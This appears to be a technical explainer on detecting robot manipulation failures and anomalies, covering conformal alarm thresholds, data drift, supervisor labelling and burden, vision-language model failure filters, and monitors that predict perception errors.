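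For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%. Guaranteeing that rate takes more than 100 normal runs, which is feasible for a robot that repeats one task all day. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would hardly help, since it would add only five real alarms to the 590. When faults are rare, recording normal runs can therefore help the supervisor more than staging more faults, provided that the stricter threshold doesn't lower recall too much.

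### When the next case is not like the last

All these limits assume that the next fault or normal run is exchangeable with the earlier ones. A new type of fault breaks this assumption. Nineteen recordings of missing pegs give no limit on how often the detector misses a hand, because a hand could get any score. Even a varied set of labelled faults limits only the average miss rate across fault types. If caught cables make up 5% of faults, the detector can miss every one of them and still meet an overall limit of 5%.

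Normal runs also change over time. Ward and colleagues list changing surroundings, operators' habits, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use. They also note that robot data are correlated over time. Correlation within a run is harmless if each run counts as one case, but successive runs may be correlated too. For example, if the sun shines on the workbench for an hour, every run in that hour may raise a false alarm.

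New tasks have a similar effect. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports results for the policy OpenVLA on the simulated LIBERO tasks. The balanced accuracy of a nearest-neighbour score was 0.758 on familiar tasks and 0.639 on unseen ones. For the Mahalanobis distance, it fell from 0.670 to 0.513, close to chance. These drops could come from a badly placed threshold, a less informative score, or both, and recalibration can correct only the threshold.

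The simplest remedy is to collect new calibration data. For their real-robot tasks, Xu and colleagues set separate thresholds from successful runs in the altered scenes, such as those with the green towel. This reduced the problem of thresholds flagging nearly every success. However, someone has to notice that conditions have changed, and the robot has to succeed several times in the new conditions before a threshold can be set.

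#### Allowing for drift

An engineer who expects some drift can make the threshold more cautious in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a method that assumes a maximum difference between past and future data and enlarges the safety margin to match. One way to measure the difference is by the largest change in the probability of any event. If the probability of a false alarm can rise by at most three percentage points, a threshold set for 2% keeps the rate at or below 5%. Setting the threshold for 2% takes 49 normal runs, compared with 19 for 5%. The maximum difference is hard to choose because data from before the change can't show how large the change will be.

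For data that are not exchangeable, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) sets its alarm threshold at a weighted quantile of earlier scores. A robot could use this method to give recent runs more weight. If the weight halves every ten runs, even an unlimited history is equivalent to only about 29 equally weighted runs. That is enough for a false alarm rate of 5% but not 1%, so a threshold that adapts quickly can't also have a very low false alarm rate.

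A robot can also test whether its data are still exchangeable. For each new run, it computes the share of earlier scores that are at least as high as the new one. If nothing has changed, these shares, known as *conformal p-values*, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A long series of low values suggests drift.

This test can miss large changes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the p-values can remain evenly spread after a drastic change, even when the score makes the best possible use of the original distribution. Suppose a score measures how far an image's brightness is from its usual value, and normal images are equally often too bright and too dark. If a new lamp makes every image too bright, but the distances from the usual value are the same as before, the scores and p-values don't change. Running the test on several scores makes such a coincidence less likely.

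#### Detectors that keep learning

When a detector learns from corrections, as ILeSiA does, every update changes its scores, so the old threshold loses its guarantee. The engineer can restore the guarantee by keeping some recordings out of training and rescoring them after each update to set a new threshold. This corrects for changes in the scores but not in the robot's behaviour. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* makes this point about groups of controllers, whose behaviour changes when their safety margins do. Similarly, an arm that pauses earlier because of a new threshold will record different images from then on.

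Checking for drift also becomes harder when a system learns from the data it monitors. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies forecasting models that adapt while in use and monitor their own errors. Errors in overlapping forecasts are correlated, and adaptation can strengthen the correlation, so the monitor's scores may not be exchangeable even before the outside world changes. A robot detector could have the same problem if it computes its score over overlapping windows of frames and updates itself on those frames. Using one score per run, from a model that stays fixed between scheduled updates, would avoid most of this problem.

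## Deciding whether an unfamiliar scene is dangerous

A hand and a new shadow can get the same novelty score, so after an alarm someone or something has to decide whether the robot may continue. In ILeSiA, a supervisor decides. Other systems use a vision-language model (VLM) to decide, or replace the novelty score with a prediction of failure.

### Asking a person

The supervisor can answer an alarm with "safe" or "risky", and only a "safe" answer reduces interruptions. A "risky" answer hardly changes the score of a scene that has already raised an alarm, but it prevents later "safe" answers from cancelling that alarm. Suppose a gloved hand lies 0.5 from an empty glove in latent space, in a GP with a length scale and prior deviation of 1. If the supervisor labels only the empty glove, as safe, the hand's score falls to 0.47 and the arm no longer stops for it. The score stays at 1 if the supervisor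 has also labelled the hand as risky.

The detector learns most when the supervisor stops the arm even though no alarm has sounded, because the score was wrong. But someone has to be watching the robot for this to happen. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes *human-gated* methods, in which a person decides when to step in, from *robot-gated* ones, in which the robot requests help. With a robot-gated method, a supervisor who waits for a request will seldom correct a fault that the detector missed.

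#### How quickly the interruptions should fall

If one "safe" label silences a harmless kind of scene for good, the expected number of false alarms in the next run, after $n$ runs, is

$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs in which scene $i$ appears. Suppose there are 20 such scenes, each appearing in 5% of runs. The supervisor then gets one false alarm per run at first, 0.36 after 20 runs and 0.05 after 60. With 200 scenes that each appear in 0.5% of runs, the rate also starts at one per run but is still 0.74 after 60. A workplace with many rare but harmless events will therefore keep interrupting its supervisor for a long time. Alarms for real faults don't decline in this way, since they should continue for as long as the faults do.

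A robot that learns from a person's corrections can also need less help because its policy improves. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports that the need for help fell in simulated driving and grid-world tasks, but the supervisors were not real people.

#### Why a new encoder needs the old images

Fine-tuning the encoder on new scenes moves the old examples in latent space. An autoencoder's training loss doesn't determine which latent number encodes which feature. If the encoder swaps two of the numbers and the decoder swaps them back, every reconstruction stays the same.

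Suppose the risk model has stored a missing peg at $(2, 0)$, and the retrained encoder puts the same image at $(0, 2)$. With a length scale of 1, the similarity between the two positions is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02, so the old label has almost no effect on the next missing peg. If the new encoder puts a straight peg at $(2, 0)$, the straight peg gets the risky label. Fine-tuning usually changes an encoder less than this, but small shifts still matter for faults close to the normal data.

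The software therefore has to keep the labelled images as well as their latent vectors. After each change to the encoder, it re-encodes all the images, refits the risk model and resets any calibrated threshold. The images need little storage. ILeSiA's largest training set of 4,050 small grey images takes up about 17 megabytes at one byte per pixel.

Leaving the encoder unchanged avoids the problem. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a visual inspection system in which people correct errors by editing the stored normal examples, without retraining. This is quick enough that the quality engineers who already review the errors can do it themselves.

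#### Measured effort

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measured how much work a robot's requests for help cause. Their robot estimates novelty from how much several copies of its policy disagree, and risk as one minus the discounted probability of completing the task from its current state. If either value passes its threshold, a person takes control, and the policy later learns from the person's actions.

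The risk estimate adds alarms for familiar but difficult moments, such as a ring wedged against the cylinder it should slide over. Harmless novelty still triggers alarms, because the system responds to any novel state regardless of its estimated risk. Hoque and colleagues designed the system this way because they don't trust the risk estimate far from its training data.

On the simulated ring task, the trained policy succeeded in 73 of 100 runs without help. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test from the training procedure reduced this to 49. With a person available, the full system succeeded in all 20 runs, compared with 12 without the novelty test and 18 without the risk test.

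Ten people then supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. ThriftyDAgger interrupted them an average of 7.9 times per session, compared with 10.0 and 22.1 times for two earlier robot-gated methods. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 and 3.0 with the earlier methods, and the players found more matching cards. In another condition, the participants watched the three robots continuously, without the game, and decided for themselves when to step in. They intervened 10.6 times, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks.

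Fewer interruptions don't always mean less work. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of interruptions, $L$ the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ the number of actions the person takes each time. While learning the ring task with a single robot, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interruptions and 43.6 human actions per successful run. The human-gated method needed 1.49 interruptions but only 20.3 actions. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less work only if each switch costs more than about 38 time steps, although the formula ignores the effort of watching.

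The robot's thresholds also depend on how often the supervisor allows requests. If the limit is 1% of time steps, each threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores. This suits a supervisor with limited time, but a percentile is a poor guide to danger because it marks the same share of past states as alarming whether the robot has been in a quiet laboratory or a crowded kitchen.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested alerts that request human help on a real Boston Dynamics Spot. Twenty people each supervised the robot's exploration in three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 cm for more than 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The third used a policy trained on 134 simulated sessions.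 This policy mostly raises an alert when the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and a person is likely to improve the outcome.

| Measure, average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | n/a | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a helpful intervention | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

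Multiplying the averages suggests that the learned policy cut useless alerts from about nine to four per session, and useful ones only from about eight to seven. Participants' trust in the robot did not differ significantly between conditions.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting false alarms per operating hour and checking whether each alert comes before the last moment when someone can safely intervene. The learned policy's 10.7 alerts in ten minutes equal 64 per hour, so the supervisor still receives about one a minute. The study also measured progress rather than danger, so the learned policy may not alert the supervisor when a robot is making good progress but driving towards a person.

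People's corrections can also be wrong. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses about 2,000 simulated runs in which eight people corrected a robot arm. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Judging whether a scene is safe is probably easier than steering an arm, but supervisors will still make some mistakes.

A robot can handle some failures without a supervisor. In 40 real trials of packing reels, the robot in *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures and recovered from 13 of them by itself, without starting any unnecessary recoveries. This works for failures with a known remedy, such as a dropped reel, but a robot can't have a remedy ready for a fault nobody has anticipated.

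### Asking a vision-language model

Rolland and colleagues use a VLM to keep harmless anomalies from stopping the robot. Their detector, FIDeL, first compares the camera image with stored normal demonstrations and runs the VLM only if the image looks anomalous.

#### Comparing images by optimal transport

FIDeL learns each task from at most a few dozen demonstrations. A pretrained network divides each image into *patches*, or small tiles, and computes a list of features for each patch. For every patch and time step, FIDeL stores the mean and standard deviation of these features across the demonstrations.

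It compares a new image with this memory by *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of patches to another. Let $M_t[p, p^*]$ be the distance between stored patch $p$ at time step $t$ and patch $p^*$ of the new image, with each feature divided by its stored standard deviation. The anomaly score is

$$s = \min_t \min_\gamma \sum_{p,\,p^*} M_t[p, p^*]\;\gamma[p, p^*]$$

where $\gamma[p, p^*]$ is the share of the image matched between the two patches. Every patch has the same total share.

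Suppose a stored image has only two patches, a cup on the left and bare table on the right, and the distance between "cup" and "table" is 4. If the cup is on the right in a new image, comparing the patches position by position gives an average distance of 4. Optimal transport matches cup with cup and table with table, so its score is 0. If the cup is missing from the new image, optimal transport has to match one of the two table patches with the stored cup, and the score is 2.

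The method therefore tolerates small movements of the camera or objects, but it can overlook a misplaced object. Real patch features contain some information about their surroundings, so a displaced cup wouldn't score exactly 0. Rolland and colleagues still list misalignments and misplaced objects among the cases where this tolerance can be a drawback. For the peg, FIDeL should detect an empty hole more easily than a rotation.

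Taking the minimum over all time steps $t$ lets FIDeL handle runs that are faster or slower than the demonstrations. But a door that is still closed at the end of a run will match an early frame and look normal. According to the paper, FIDeL has a similar problem with tasks such as pressing buttons in a particular order.

#### From anomaly to failure

FIDeL sets a conformal limit for each patch at each time step. It flags the image if more than a user-chosen percentage of patches exceed their limits. With 256 patches and a setting of 5%, for example, at least 13 patches have to exceed their limits, so an image containing an unfamiliar thin cable might not be flagged.

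For a flagged image, the VLM, Qwen 2.5-7B, receives

- a description of the task,
- the most similar normal frame,
- the current image, and
- a heatmap of the most anomalous patches.

The robot has to identify what is different about a scene and decide whether the difference is harmless or a failure. For example, it should treat stray screws on the bench as harmless but a dropped soldering iron as a failure.

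The anomaly score alone beat logpZO's AUROC by about four points on soldering and five on BotFails. With the filter, FIDeL recognised 85.8% of the moments with a failure but also flagged 25.2% of those without one. The filter recovered much of the 23% loss that harmless anomalies had caused on soldering.

The paper also reports that FIDeL's accuracy on BotFails was 17.38% higher than that of existing methods. The other systems also use different anomaly scores and thresholds, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of the filter alone.

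The filter can't improve recall because the VLM receives only images that FIDeL has flagged. It can only remove alarms, and in the paper's soldering example it removed a few correct ones along with the false ones. If the anomaly detector catches 95% of failures and the VLM wrongly dismisses 10% of those, the combined system catches about 86%.

#### How well the models recognise failure

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell from the instruction and a recording of the attempt if a robot had succeeded. The test used 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, of which 1,176 were failures.

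The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.77 across the sources, where 0.5 is chance. The models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, but much worse when the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully seated. On a set of precise assembly tasks, the average was 0.52 and no model exceeded 0.60.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probably the model in FIDeL's filter, averaged only 0.555 on its own, barely better than chance. FIDeL makes the task easier by providing a normal frame for comparison and a heatmap that shows where to look, which may explain why the filter is still useful.

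*FailBench* also includes 144 recordings from BotFails, on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.67 and the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75. But Navasardyan and colleagues counted a BotFails recording as a failure if any of its frames was anomalous, and some of those anomalies are harmless. A model that correctly ignored a stray object could therefore lose points.

Training a VLM specifically to detect robot failures did not help. All five specialised models scored lower on average than the general models they came from, though two were lower by only 0.002 to 0.003. RoboFAC-7B, one of the five, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set with 79.7% failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, it identified all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

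The researchers also read some of Gemma's reasoning and found that it tended to default to success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the gripper dropped an apple before reaching a bowl, but Gemma described the apple as being in the bowl. The researchers followed no fixed procedure for this reading, so the finding is only suggestive. This tendency would be a serious weakness in a filter, because it would cancel correct alarms. Longer reasoning is unlikely to help, because Gemma's wrong answers already had longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464.

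Cropping the image raised Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797. A model first marked the part of the scene that would show the outcome, and Gemini 3 Flash then judged only that part. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and accuracy on the assembly tasks was still only 0.591. A majority vote of the three best models gave a similarly small gain but took about three times the computation.

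These figures are for finished attempts. A filter like FIDeL's has to decide during the run, when the outcome is often not yet visible.

#### Putting a labelled fault in the prompt

A VLM's prompt could include a supervisor's single labelled fault as an example. FIDeL's prompt contains a normal frame but no fault, and the models in *FailBench* were given only the attempt they had to judge, so neither study shows whether a fault example would help.

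Adding an example image to the prompt leaves the encoder and the length scales unchanged, so it can't make the anomaly score less sensitive to other faults. A wrong example is also easy to remove. However, the VLM could still focus on an incidental feature of the example, such as a dark glove.

A suitable test would use the same flagged images twice, with and without one labelled fault in the prompt. The images should include other instances of that fault, different kinds of faults and harmless anomalies. Repeating the test with different examples would show how much the choice of example matters, as it did with the outlier photographs.

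### Failures that the robot records as successes

A robot may also finish a run and record a success even though the task failed. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied these *false successes* in simulation with a two-armed robot that either passed a cube between its grippers or inserted a peg. A simple check based on the arms' own sensors had marked all 500 runs of each task as successful, but 238 of the cube runs and 159 of the peg runs had failed.

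One detector used the speeds of the arm joints. The other used only three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, vertical position and visible area. Each learned from labelled runs, and the test set contained 150 runs per task.

| Task | Data | False successes detected | Real successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | Joint speeds | 97% | 3% |
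| Passing a cube | Camera image | 99% | 1% |
| Inserting a peg | Joint speeds | 65% | 19% |
| Inserting a peg | Camera image | 94% | 1% |

The peg failures were therefore partly hidden from the joint sensors, but mostly visible to the camera. The difference is probably larger on a real robot, because the simulator added no sensor noise and the joint detector relied on tiny speed differences that real sensors would not pick up. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's movements contained information about the peg that they might not contain under another controller.

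Bedi's detector worked well with three numbers from one image, while large VLMs did little better than chance on real assembly tasks. The two tests differ greatly, because the detector learned from hundreds of labelled runs of a single task, and a simple colour filter could find the object. Still, the result suggests that an engineer who knows which object determines the outcome should measure that object directly before using a general model to assess the whole scene.

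### Predicting what the perception system will miss

In many cases the robot only needs to determine whether its perception will work in a scene, not whether the scene is new. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor called KGFP to predict when an object detector will miss a person. An image counts as unsafe if the detector misses someone and safe if it finds everyone, regardless of whether the scene is strange or ordinary.

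The labels require no extra human work if a dataset already marks where the people are. The researchers ran the object detector YOLOv8 on COCO, a collection of about 64,000 everyday photographs, and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. KGFP then learned to turn the detector's internal features and those of a general image network, DINO, into two lists of 64 numbers. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones, so the angle between them serves as the risk score.

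The researchers chose a threshold that rejects about 5% of safe images, and measured what percentage of people YOLOv8 had found in the remaining images. They compared KGFP with novelty scores, including a nearest-neighbour distance, on new photographs from COCO and on six unfamiliar kinds of image, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather.

| Monitor | AUROC, COCO | People found, COCO | AUROC, unfamiliar images | People found, unfamiliar images |
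|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 64.3% | n/a | 29.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.543 | 65.1% | 0.689 | 32.8% |
| KGFP | 0.929 | 84.5% | 0.803 | 34.2% |

The novelty score barely predicted missed people on ordinary photographs, because these resemble the detector's training data and their novelty has little to do with its mistakes. Unlike the novelty score, KGFP also had labels. A simpler network with the same labels and both sets of features reached 83.7% on COCO, so the angle contributes less than one percentage point.

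KGFP's advantage nearly disappeared on unfamiliar images. The paper's conclusion says YOLOv8 detected 85% of the people in the images KGFP accepted, whether familiar or unfamiliar, but the results section gives 34.2% for the unfamiliar ones. Those included cartoons and tattoos, which are extreme tests for a factory robot, and in bad weather the figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Even so, a monitor that learns from failures in familiar scenes can't replace a novelty alarm.

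An engineer could train a similar monitor for a robot arm by running the arm's peg or hand detector on annotated recordings and noting where the detector fails. The monitor would need far more labelled images than a supervisor could provide by pressing a button after a fault. Public image collections could supply most of the hand images, but somebody would have to record and annotate the images of a particular factory's pegs.
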